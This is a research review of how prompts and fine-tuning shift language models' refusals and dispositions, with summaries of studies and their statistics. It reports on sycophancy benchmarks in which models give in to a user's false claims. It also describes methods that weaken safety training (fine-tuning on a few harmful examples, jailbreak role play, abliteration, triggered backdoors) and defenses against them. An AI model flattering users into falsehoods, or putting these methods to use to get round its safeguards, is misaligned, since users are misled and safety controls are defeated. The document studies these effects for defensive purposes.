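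### A theorem about prompt length

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a long enough prompt can always bring back a behavior that training has made rare. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a behavior such as politeness. A model's score after a prompt is the expected score of its next sentence.

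The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The model is a mixture of a bad and a good component, like the two modes in the previous section. The prior probability of the bad one, π, is greater than zero.
- The bad component stays bad. Its average score is at most some negative number g, whatever the prompt.
- The components stay distinguishable. After any number of sentences drawn from the bad component, the next such sentence supplies on average more than β nats of evidence for that component.

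Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below g + ε, and it needs no more than about

(1/β) · [ln(1/π) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] sentences.

The proof adds up the evidence each sentence gives for the bad component. Sentences from that component give more than β nats each on average, so at least one sequence of n sentences must give more than βn nats. That sequence multiplies the odds of the bad component by more than e^(βn), and the whole model's score approaches that component's score at the same exponential rate.

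With β = 0.5, π = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 22 sentences, and for a prior of one in a million it is 36. Both are about 8 more than the corresponding transition points, because the theorem requires the bad component to dominate almost completely, not just reach even odds. Always picking the best of 100 responses adds at most ln(100)/β to the bound, or about nine sentences here. A prompt that asks for good behavior raises the bound in proportion to the prompt's length, and in a conversation the model's well-behaved replies also raise it.

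Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated the bad component with a version of Llama 2 13B chat fine-tuned to be disagreeable. They estimated that ln(1/π)/β was about three sentences, and the original chat model turned disagreeable after about that many. An aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

#### Where the theorem does not apply

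The guarantee disappears if π is zero, because ln(1/π) is then infinite. The theorem also doesn't cover every behavior with a nonzero probability. For example, a model might write a rude sentence once in a million times, at random, so that one rude sentence never makes another more likely. That model has no lasting rude component for a prompt to bring out, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The assumption about β can also fail. Wolf and colleagues show that their proof still holds if evidence per sentence shrinks as n^(−η), for η below 1. The total then grows as n^(1−η), the same form that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to demonstrations. But if evidence shrank faster than 1/n, the total would stay below a fixed limit, and no prompt of any length could elicit a behavior with a low enough prior. A real model's context window also limits how long the prompt can be.

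The bound is also an upper limit on the length of the shortest such prompt, so a shorter one may exist. It counts sentences, so it is hard to compare with a count of demonstrations. Scoring whole paragraphs instead of sentences would change both π and β.

### Why a shot is not a fixed unit

Counts of demonstrations are comparable only if each demonstration provides a similar amount of evidence. Longer examples usually provide more, as Arora and colleagues found with artificial text, and near-duplicates add less than independent examples. Their content matters even more. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) reports that two examples that treat the minus sign as a plus, such as 7 − 4 = 11, made every tested frontier model answer 11 to 8 − 3. Pretraining must have strongly favored ordinary subtraction, but the examples are nearly impossible under that rule,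 so each provides far more evidence than a typical rude reply, which even a polite model might occasionally write. If the new rule had a prior of one in a billion, two examples providing just over 10 nats of evidence each would be enough to offset it.

The order of the demonstrations can matter as much as their number. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small base models eight labeled examples and asked them to label descriptions as "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labeled "cat", accuracy on dog descriptions fell to between 0 and 12% across six models of up to 8 billion parameters. Replacing the last example with a correctly labeled dog raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, even though the other seven were still labeled "cat". Replacing the first example instead had no effect.

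A plain sum of log-odds can't explain this. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) models the discounting of old evidence described in the previous section by raising the previous belief to a power below one before each update, so the latest demonstration counts the most. But in the curve of Bigelow and colleagues, each additional demonstration counts for less. Both assumptions produce curves that flatten as the prompt grows, so a plot of averages over random orders may not distinguish them, but moving one opposing example from the start of the prompt to the end would.

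#### A jump between seven and eight examples

Liu also varied how many of the eight examples carried the misleading label. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% with seven misleading labels and 0% with eight. Liu suggests that the model commits to an answer at a threshold instead of updating smoothly. However, changing the eighth label also removes the only remaining "dog" from the prompt, and the models rarely used a label that was missing from their examples. When the labels were nonsense words from a list of five, the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

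Liu considers the nonsense-word result inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' theory, because varied nonsense should carry no information about the task. The result conflicts with the theory only if the model's possible concepts are all about what the labels mean. A Bayesian learner that also considered the hypothesis "all answers come from this list" would behave much like Liu's models. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that choice of concepts than against Bayesian updating.

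When given misleading labels, Llama-3.2-1B still represented the correct answer in its middle layers, but its later layers overrode it. Liu could decode the correct answer from those middle layers nearly 100% of the time, although the final answers were wrong.

### When no tested number is enough

Some of the clearest cases in which demonstrations fail to reverse a disposition involve labels with familiar meanings. Researchers show a model positive reviews labeled "negative" and negative reviews labeled "positive", then check whether it labels new reviews the same way. A model that fully adopts the swapped labels scores 0% when graded against the true ones. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), only larger models could adopt the swapped labels. When every example had a flipped label, the accuracy of GPT-3 models fell to about chance, but not clearly below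 it.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, with up to eight flipped examples, and concluded that models of this size cannot reverse the meanings of labels. The main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero, but it would be zero for any model because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which always differ. The share of answers that match the flipped label is more informative. After eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the flipped labels on 52 to 53% of movie reviews but only 21% of news topics.

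On reviews, the model was therefore about at its transition point after eight examples. It may have been halfway to adopting the new rule, or conflicting signals may have reduced it to guessing. Only longer prompts could distinguish the two. Bigelow and colleagues tested longer prompts on financial news with three rotated sentiment labels. The model adopted the rotated labels but needed substantially more examples than for the personas. "Cannot" in Krishna Kumar's conclusion is therefore best read as "does not within eight examples".

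A model may also fail to switch because of how it uses examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning made models worse at following flipped labels. Further fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability, even though the tasks contained no flipped labels. This training taught the models to rely more on the examples, which would lower the transition points of many unrelated behaviors. A researcher comparing two models should therefore also measure how quickly each picks up a pattern that neither has been trained for or against.

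A model may also lack the ability that the demonstrations call for. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using edited images such as a peacock with three legs. Models often answered that the peacock had two, the usual number. Sixteen examples of questions answered from what the image showed raised accuracy on edited images by 27 percentage points for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 15 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, so the examples had weakened the models' reliance on prior expectations and not merely taught the answer format.

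The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter model got worse on questions about which way an object faced. Wang and colleagues found that examples help little when a model's visual skill is weak. For such a model, a high transition point would reflect this weakness more than a strong expectation. Similarly, if a model in its rude mode is rude only 30% of the time, as in one case in the previous section, the curve never reaches 50%.

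### Other yardsticks

#### Steering strength

A researcher can also measure how much steering, without any demonstrations, makes a behavior 50% likely. In the equation of Bigelow and colleagues, this amount is −b/a. Measuring steering avoids the problems of demonstration order, length and redundancy, but it requires access to the model's activations. The unit also depends on the steering direction, so two personas with the same prior can need different amounts of steering.

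Steering also works only within a limited range of strengths. In Llama, its effect on the log-odds was roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1, and the persona's probability kept rising up to a strength of about 1.5 or 3, depending on the persona. Beyond that, answers drifted towards chance, even after many demonstrations. If each unit of strength added 2 nats to the log-odds, overcoming a prior of one in a million would take about seven units, well outside the usable range. In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

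#### Turns of pressure

Researchers measure sycophancy, the tendency to side with users at the expense of the truth, by counting the turns before a model gives in. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced Turn of Flip, the average turn at which a model first departs from the expected position, and measured it over five turns. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei et al., 2026) extended the test to 25 turns, with a second model playing a stubborn, mistaken user who adapts each objection to the last reply. *SPINE* has 100 questions that assume something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 that assume a stereotype. A model has collapsed when it asserts the assumption as true in its own voice.

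| Model | False assumption, collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The closest equivalent to a transition point is the turn by which half of the conversations have collapsed. On false assumptions, Gemini and DeepSeek reached it within 5 turns, Claude between 5 and 10, and GPT-5.6 Terra between 10 and 15. On stereotypes, Claude and GPT-5.6 Terra didn't reach it within 25 turns. The totals include a few questions the models got wrong before any pressure, up to 8% of the false assumptions for DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its score.

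These totals would rise with length even if pressure never built up, because a conversation ends at its first collapse. A model with a constant 5% chance of collapsing on each turn would collapse in 23% of conversations within 5 turns and 72% within 25. GPT-5.6 Terra's results on false assumptions show no sign of growing pressure. It collapsed in 25% of conversations in the first five turns and in 27% of the remaining ones in the next five. In each later block of five turns, it collapsed in only 11 to 17% of the conversations that remained. The rate may have dropped because the remaining conversations were about the questions on which its position was firmest.

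Turns, like shots, vary in how much they affect a model. Tang and colleagues found that models weakened their positions most often in turns that used emotional appeals, 44% of the time. Models could also give in without losing track of the truth. In those with readable reasoning, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50 to 89% of the collapses the team examined.

*FIGS* (2026) criticizes the five-turn benchmark for recording only persistence. The benchmark's simulated user never offers a good reason to change position, so a model that resists pressure but would yield to a good argument scores the same as one that would resist any argument. Transition points have the same weakness, since a model unaffected by its context would appear to have the strongest disposition.

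## Safety prompts and prompt templates after fine-tuning

A safety prompt is an easy remedy for a model whose refusals have weakened, because a deployer can add it to every conversation without retraining the model. Experiments on fine-tuned models show that it often works, but that fine-tuning can also weaken or even reverse its effect. The result depends largely on what kind of answer followed the safety prompt in the training data.

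### Harmless data can erode refusals

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data for a particular job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this can weaken refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on popular datasets of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

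After one pass over the Alpaca dataset, the share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on another dataset, Dolly, produced rates of 23.9% and 12.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their safety training as they learn new material, or that training on helpful answers may work against the tendency to refuse. On the Bayesian view, either process would raise the prior odds of compliance.

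In these tests, each model kept the system prompt it was trained with. This isolated the effect of the training. It is also common practice, because a model usually performs a task best under the conditions in which it learned it.

### Fine-tuning without the safety prompt

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the prompt used in fine-tuning differs from the one used at deployment. They recommend "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", in which the developer fine-tunes without a safety prompt and adds one at deployment.

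In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained copies of Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They trained some copies with a minimal template that only marks the user's message, and others with the same template plus the safety prompt that Meta recommends for Llama 2. They then tested every copy with both templates on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful requests from four categories on which fine-tuned models tend to fail. The choice of test mattered, because one model had an attack success rate of 11.00% on DirectHarm4 but only 0.26% on AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests.

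With the safety prompt, the original model complied with none of the 400 requests. When the model was fine-tuned and tested with the prompt, attack success rose to 18.08%. When the prompt was used only at test time, attack success was 1.08%. Accuracy on the math problems was 33.51% with the prompt in both stages and 30.00% with it only at test time. The original model had solved 6.52% with the prompt and 20.32% without it, so adding the prompt only at test time kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

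The table gives attack success on DirectHarm4 for this experiment and two others. OpenOrca is a general collection of instructions and answers. The last column shows how much the safety prompt changes the log-odds of a harmful answer, calculated from the average rates. A negative number means the prompt makes harmful answers less likely.

| Model and training data | Safety prompt in training | Tested without it | Tested with it | Effect of the prompt (nats) |
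|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | – | 2.75% | 0% | – |
| Llama, math | No | 11.00% | 1.08% | −2.4 |
| Llama, math | Yes | 6.83% | 18.08% | +1.1 |
| Llama, OpenOrca | No | 36.25% | 2.50% | −3.1 |
| Llama, OpenOrca | Yes | 18.50% | 21.50% | +0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no fine-tuning | – | 27.25% | 0.75% | −3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, math | No | 22.75% | 4.50% | −1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, math | Yes | 36.25% | 27.00% | −0.4 |

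Lyu and colleagues found that the Llama model fine-tuned on math with the safety prompt was safer without the prompt than with it. The prompt was meant to reduce harmful answers but now increased them, a reversal discussed further in the later section on behavior tied to its training context. For the model fine-tuned on OpenOrca with the safety prompt, the prompt made almost no difference. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it still reduced harm, but only slightly.

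Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo without the safety prompt still weakened the prompt's effect, from 3.9 nats to 1.8. The 3.9 estimate is rough because it is based on three harmful answers out of 400.

Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral 7B Instruct and, with smaller differences, in a Llama model trained on medical conversations. Stopping training early was a poor substitute for changing the prompt. With matching templates, math accuracy and attack success generally rose together during training, so stopping early tended to lower both.

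The safety prompt gave less protection against an automated search for text that defeats refusals. Against the Llama model trained on math with the minimal template, this attack succeeded 36.67% of the time without the safety prompt and 15.00% with it. Against the original model with the safety prompt, it succeeded 2% of the time. For direct requests, a safety prompt can offset most of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, but it doesn't make the model as robust as the original. Lyu and colleagues assume that the deployer controls the template and that users can only fill in their message, so users can't remove the safety prompt.

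### Why matching templates does worse

In ordinary fine-tuning data, every request receives a cooperative answer. If each training example also begins with the safety prompt, the model learns to cooperate after seeing that prompt, which becomes a weaker cue for refusing. If the examples omit the safety prompt, the model mostly keeps the link it learned earlier between the prompt and refusing.

Results with two other safety prompts fit this explanation. One is a "self-reminder", which places safety instructions before and after the user's message. The other is a single demonstration of the model refusing an unsafe request. Lyu and colleagues tested each prompt on the math model. When they trained the model with the minimal template and added the safety prompt only at test time, attack success was 0.17% with the self-reminder and 0.42% with the demonstration. When they also used the safety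 prompt in training, the rates were 21.50% and 27.58%.

Training with Meta's safety prompt also weakened another safety prompt, the self-reminder, which left the attack success rate at 6.92%. The model had therefore learned something about safety instructions in general as well as about Meta's prompt.

Changing the template after fine-tuning can make a model less safe, so the content of the safety prompt must have an effect of its own. For a model trained with the minimal template, switching to the Alpaca template, which has its own fixed wording but no safety instructions, raised the attack success rate from 11.00% to 20.50%. This result conflicts with the simpler explanation that fine-tuning changes behavior only under the exact template used in training, so that any other template restores the old behavior. Some results do fit that explanation, such as those for a model trained on math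 with the Alpaca template, which had an attack success rate of 46.42% under that template and 8.08% under the minimal one. Lyu and colleagues say the mechanism is not yet well understood.

Fine-tuning can also give a prompt an effect it lacked before. Qi and colleagues wrote 10 examples in which the model adopted the identity of an obedient agent and carried out harmless requests. Under a system prompt introducing that identity, none of the original GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the worst harmfulness score. After 10 passes over the examples, 87.3% did under the same prompt. The examples contained no harmful content, so the model had learned how to respond to the prompt, not how to answer harmful requests.

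### Safety examples and disguised requests

A developer can also mix refusals into the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses to the math problems. Attack success on DirectHarm4 then fell to 2.50% with the safety prompt in both training and testing, and to 0.25% with the minimal template in both. However, most of the added requests were single-sentence commands much like the test requests.

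To test a different kind of request, the researchers had GPT-4 write 100 questions that begin like math problems and end by asking for a social media post that encourages dangerous behavior. The original Llama model complied with 4% of them under the minimal template and none with the safety prompt. After fine-tuning on math, the model complied much more often.

| Use of the safety prompt | Math problems only | Math problems and safety examples |
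|---|---|---|
| Never | 22% | 14% |
| Training and testing | 38% | 12% |
| Testing only | 5% | 4% |

The disguise probably works because it makes the questions resemble the fine-tuning data, in which the model always gave an answer. The safety examples did not look like math problems, so they helped less on disguised requests than on direct ones. Adding the safety prompt only at test time worked about equally well with or without the safety examples.

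The difference between 38% and 5% is too large to be due to chance. The difference between 12% and 4% is less certain, because each figure comes from one run on 100 questions. All 100 questions also ask for nearly the same thing, so the test covers one disguise and one kind of harm.

### Adding demonstrations to a safety prompt

The refusal demonstration worked well by itself in the experiments on Llama. A deployer might try to improve on it by combining demonstrations with a written safety prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such combinations in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, using chat models that had received no further fine-tuning. They disguised harmful requests with six kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, for example by asking the model to play an amoral character.

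The study compared two short safety prompts. A role prompt told the model that it was a safe and harmless assistant, and a task prompt told it that its task was to give safe responses. Both also told it to refuse harmful requests. Each prompt appeared alone or with three demonstrations of either answering ordinary questions or refusing harmful requests.

The safety prompts were effective without demonstrations. On AdvBench, Qwen3-8B responded safely to 75.6% of the disguised requests with no safety prompt, 98.8% with the role prompt and 93.1% with the task prompt. The next table shows how much the demonstrations changed the rate of safe responses, in percentage points.

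| Model | Role prompt, ordinary answers | Role prompt, refusals | Task prompt, ordinary answers | Task prompt, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. Their claim about task prompts has better support. Their average gain of about two points for role prompts leaves out Qwen3-8B with reasoning, while their average losses for task prompts include it. With all five models, the average change for role prompts is +0.1 points for ordinary answers and −0.9 for refusals. The average change for role prompts across all four datasets is also slightly negative.

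Task prompts lost 3 to 4 points across the four datasets, but the results varied so much that a deployer could not predict the effect on a particular model. The experiment also used only one wording of each prompt, so the difference between the role and task prompts may come from their specific wording rather than from the use of a role or a task.

The refusal demonstrations don't fit the simple Bayesian sum, in which each one should count as evidence for refusing. They made the models less safe in six of the ten combinations. Wang and colleagues argue that demonstrations draw attention away from the task instruction by making the prompt longer. But a role prompt of similar length would do the same, so this can't explain why the two prompts would differ. Demonstrations of refusing plainly worded harmful requests may instead make a disguised request look like a different kind of request, to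 which the refusals don't apply. Lyu and colleagues tested their refusal demonstration on undisguised requests, which may be why it worked so much better.

### Deliberately harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals as a side effect, while fine-tuning on harmful answers trains compliance directly and needs very little data. Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% with 10 examples, for less than $0.20. With 100 examples, Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 80.0%.

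Mixing in refusals helped but did not fully restore the original model's safety. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the harmless Alpaca data, 250 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 refusals did no better.

#### A secret prefix that calls up refusals

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can't choose its customers' data, but it controls the training and the final prompt. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses that control in a method called BackdoorAlign. The method uses a backdoor trigger to produce refusals, whereas attackers usually hide harmful behavior behind one, as in the cases in the next section.

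The provider generates a secret prefix of 150 random tokens. It then writes 11 harmful questions paired with refusals, puts the prefix in front of their system prompts, and mixes these examples into the customer's data. The customer's own examples do not get the prefix. After training, the provider adds the prefix to every conversation.

Wang and colleagues tested the method against 100 harmful examples. They counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so their rates are not comparable with rates based on GPT-4's scores.

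| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| 100 harmful examples | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| Harmful examples and 11 refusals | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| Harmful examples and 11 refusals with the prefix | 3.64% | 14.91% |

In Llama, the prefix brought attack success almost back to its original level. Without the prefix, the same model's rate was 26.18%, so the harmful disposition was still in the weights and the prefix was overriding it. When Wang and colleagues gave the same random tokens to the model that had trained on refusals without a prefix, attack success fell only from 34.91% to 33.09%, so the tokens' effect came from training.

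The method also worked when the harmful examples were a small part of a useful dataset. When Wang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of summarizing dialogues, attack success was 72.00% with no defense, 22.55% with ordinary refusals and 10.55% with the prefix. The summaries were only slightly worse. But the choice of refusals made a large difference. The 11 questions came from the same 11 categories as the test questions, and when a language model generated the safety examples instead, attack success in the main Llama experiment was 20.73%.

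#### Two opposite designs

Lyu and colleagues advise developers to keep the safety prompt out of training, while BackdoorAlign depends on including one. The two findings are compatible because in each case the model learned to associate the prompt with the kind of answer that followed it in training. When Lyu and colleagues included the safety prompt, it came before cooperative answers. In BackdoorAlign, it comes only before refusals, and the harmful answers appear only without it.

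The contrast also explains why the prefix must stay secret. A customer who knew it could place it before harmful answers in the uploaded data and teach the model the opposite association. This is one reason Wang and colleagues prefer random tokens to a readable prompt. Random tokens also worked better than readable prompts, which had attack success rates of 7.64% for Llama's default safety prompt and 7.27% for one written by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggest that unusual text is easier for a model to learn as a trigger.

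#### Would an ordinary safety prompt be enough?

None of the three groups ran the most direct test, which would add an ordinary safety prompt to a model trained on harmful answers, without any special training to support the prompt. Qi and colleagues trained and tested their harmful models with a system prompt that told them to carry out users' instructions, and Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmless data. BackdoorAlign's tests come closest, but its random tokens were not a safety instruction, and its readable safety prompts had appeared with refusals in training.

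A rough calculation suggests that an ordinary safety prompt would not be enough. In the Llama model trained on math, the safety prompt lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by 2.4 nats. The harmfully trained Llama had an attack success rate of 94.91%, or log-odds of about 2.9, so the same reduction would still leave attack success at about 62%. The real effect could be larger or smaller, since the two studies judged answers differently and harmful training may change how strongly safety instructions affect a model.

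### Letting the original model write the answer

Two methods from 2026 leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and add a second model at deployment. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues use the original model, from before fine-tuning, as the second model. The fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to keep the answer unless it contains a specific error, and writes the final response.

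This works well for skills that fine-tuning has damaged. For example, Tang and colleagues trained three models to estimate the nutrients in meals described in English. The original models answered in the language of the question 77.3% of the time, but the fine-tuned ones did so only 1.9% of the time. The two-step method raised this to 73.7% and kept most of the improvement in nutrition estimates. Across 19 pairs of models, the method recovered an average of 94.2% of the general ability lost in fine-tuning.

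Safety was the exception. Tang and colleagues paired seven models with versions whose refusals had been removed by abliteration, a direct edit to the weights. On a set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate was 17.43% for the original models and 71.07% for the edited ones. When the original models read the edited models' answers and wrote the final response, the rate was 62.25%, so the method recovered only 16.44% of the lost safety. Recovery ranged from 1.31% for Qwen3-4B to 38.71% for Gemma-4-12B.

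The original models' weights were intact, so the harmful behavior in the second step came from the context. A harmful answer and an instruction to preserve it overrode the safety training of models that would usually refuse. Tang and colleagues point out that their instruction said nothing about safety and may have led the models to check whether the answer met the request before asking whether they should fulfill it. An instruction to refuse harmful requests might work better, but the experiment did not include one.

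In their Bayesian analysis, each mode handles a different kind of task. If reading the fine-tuned model's answer never reduces any mode's probability by more than a fraction ρ, the two-step method's error on questions outside the fine-tuned specialty can exceed the original model's by at most −ln(1 − ρ) nats. This limit is about 0.1 nats when ρ is 0.1, but the condition that ρ is small probably failed. If a harmful answer cuts the probability of the refusing mode by 90%, the limit rises to 2.3 nats, which allows a large change in behavior.

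### A separate network that decides when to refuse

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) moves the decision to refuse from the fine-tuned model to a small side network with 3 to 4% as many parameters. The side network uses the fine-tuned model's internal activations on a prompt to score the prompt for harmfulness. If the score is above a threshold, the user receives a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

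Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a side network made for one version may not suit another, and training a new one for each version would be slow. Aliev and colleagues therefore trained side networks for models fine-tuned on 18 datasets, then trained a second network to produce a side network's weights from a model's activations. For a newly fine-tuned model, they run 50 prompts from its field through the model, average the activations at each layer and generate a side network in a single step.

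They tested this on versions of Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B fine-tuned on 12 datasets that were not used to train the weight-generating network. Fine-tuning had raised average harmful response rates from 1–5% to 19–31%, depending on the model and the set of requests. HyperSafe reduced the rate to below 1% for every fine-tuned model. Average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, although the LLaMA models for news classification and general instructions each lost more than three points.

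Retraining reduced accuracy more for LLaMA. A rival method that further trains each model on a single safety example reduced the average harmful rates to between 0.4% and 2.3%, but it also lowered average accuracy from 69.3% to 54.0%. With HyperSafe, accuracy was 68.5%. Under the rival method, some models kept nearly all their accuracy while others lost most of it.

HyperSafe's results look far better than those of the two-step method, but the tests differed in difficulty. Aliev and colleagues used models damaged by harmless fine-tuning, while Tang and colleagues used models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. The difference in design probably matters too, because HyperSafe judges the request before it has been answered, when the context contains no harmful answer that could influence the decision.

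HyperSafe leaves the harmful disposition in place and only stops it from showing. With the side network, the model gives harmful answers less often than it did before fine-tuning, so HyperSafe adds a stricter filter rather than just restoring the original model's judgment. Such a filter might also make the model refuse harmless questions about dangerous subjects. The accuracy tests are a poor check for this because their questions cover subjects such as math, common sense and news, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

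## Implanted backdoors and learned quirks

A backdoor is a behavior trained to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. It resembles a trained disposition because training put it in the weights, and a prompted one because only certain contexts bring it out. Backdoors are hard to override with either prompts or training. Text that a deployer adds to the prompt has to counteract a response that training may have made almost certain when the trigger is present. A developer who retrains the model usually doesn't know the trigger, so the new data may never affect the model's response to it.

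### Clean examples against a trigger

In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a defense that requires neither knowledge of the trigger nor access to the model's weights. The deployer keeps a pool of correctly labeled examples and places several of them before each input to the possibly poisoned model.

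The main experiments used Llama 2 7B to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, tweets into four emotions, and questions into six types. Poisoned training data had taught the model to give one target label whenever the input contained a trigger. The trigger was a rare token, a fixed sentence, a Biblical style or an unusual sentence structure. Attack success is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model gave the target label.

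Each cell below gives attack success with no examples, then with five random examples per class, then with examples that also explain their labels.

| Trigger | Movie reviews | Emotions in tweets | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 99% → 17% → 10% | 31% → 8% → 6% | 99% → 40% → 12% |
| Fixed sentence | 99% → 60% → 53% | 40% → 7% → 6% | 100% → 2% → 0.2% |
| Biblical style | 69% → 38% → 28% | 76% → 27% → 23% | 52% → 0.4% → 0% |
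| Sentence structure | 100% → 55% → 40% | 91% → 24% → 23% | 100% → 6% → 0.2% |

Examples helped in every case, and explanations helped further. But on movie reviews, three of the four triggers still worked at least 28% of the time. Choosing examples that resembled the input was no better overall than choosing them at random. The examples hardly affected accuracy on clean movie reviews but lowered accuracy on question types from about 97% to 90%.

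Mo and colleagues also tested triggers hidden in the task instruction, using a smaller model, Flan-T5-large. When the task was to classify questions by type, one clean example per class cut attack success to below 1% for five of six triggers. The sixth, an encoded instruction, still worked 33% of the time.

### Why labels may be easier to restore than opinions

The same remedy worked much less well on open-ended writing. Mo and colleagues tested it on versions of Llama 2 7B that had learned to write negatively about either Joe Biden or OpenAI. The demonstrations were objective answers about contrasting subjects, such as Donald Trump and DeepMind. With the best set of demonstrations, the share of negative answers fell from 49% to 35% for Biden and from 81% to 55% for OpenAI. A clean model's rates were 1% for Biden and 6% for OpenAI.

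In log-odds, those reductions are about 0.5 and 1.2 nats. Five random examples per class weakened the rare-token backdoor in movie reviews by 6.3 nats, but the Biblical-style one by only 1.3. So some classification backdoors are about as hard to weaken as the open-ended ones.

Classification is still probably easier. A labeled example shows the whole task, and the answer is a single choice from a short list, so correcting that choice corrects the whole answer. A negative opinion can enter a long answer at many points, and a fair paragraph about DeepMind gives the model little guidance on how to write about OpenAI.

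A simple Bayesian calculation does not easily explain the successes. The two hypotheses about the model are "label correctly" and "label correctly unless the trigger is present". A clean example without the trigger is equally probable under both, so any number of such examples provides no evidence for one over the other. Only a triggered input with its correct label would be evidence against the backdoor, and the clean pool would contain one only by accident.

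Some other effect must explain most of the drop. The examples may lead the model to work out the task from the context instead of relying on what it learned in fine-tuning. They may also make the prompt so unlike the fine-tuning prompts, which contained no examples, that everything learned there weakens, including the backdoor. One of Mo and colleagues' side experiments supports the second explanation, because models were more accurate when the test prompts resembled their fine-tuning prompts. Their original model became less accurate at classifying question types when they added examples at test time, but a model fine-tuned with examples in its prompts scored 83% without them and 98% with five per class.

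A further test, on movie reviews with Llama 3 8B, used examples from unrelated tasks such as general-knowledge questions. Averaged over five triggers, attack success was 99% with no examples, 41% with movie-review examples and 55% with unrelated ones, so most of the reduction didn't require examples of the task. However, the researchers selected the unrelated examples for their estimated influence on the answer, so they weren't neutral text, and they lowered average accuracy on clean inputs from 97% to 88%. Having the model describe the input before labeling it worked better than either set of examples, reducing average attack success to 28% with no loss of accuracy.

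#### Definitions instead of demonstrations

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, tested another kind of added text on chat models with backdoors that produce harmful answers. They added dictionary definitions of keywords from the user's message to the prompt. The definitions lowered the attack success rate in all 15 combinations of five models and three kinds of attack, but never by more than 10 percentage points. The average success rate fell from 43% to 39%.

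Changing the weights reduced attack success far more. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a clean copy of the original model on a small amount of trusted data, then merged its weights with those of the backdoored model. Merging alone lowered average attack success to 5%, and adding the definitions brought it to 4%.

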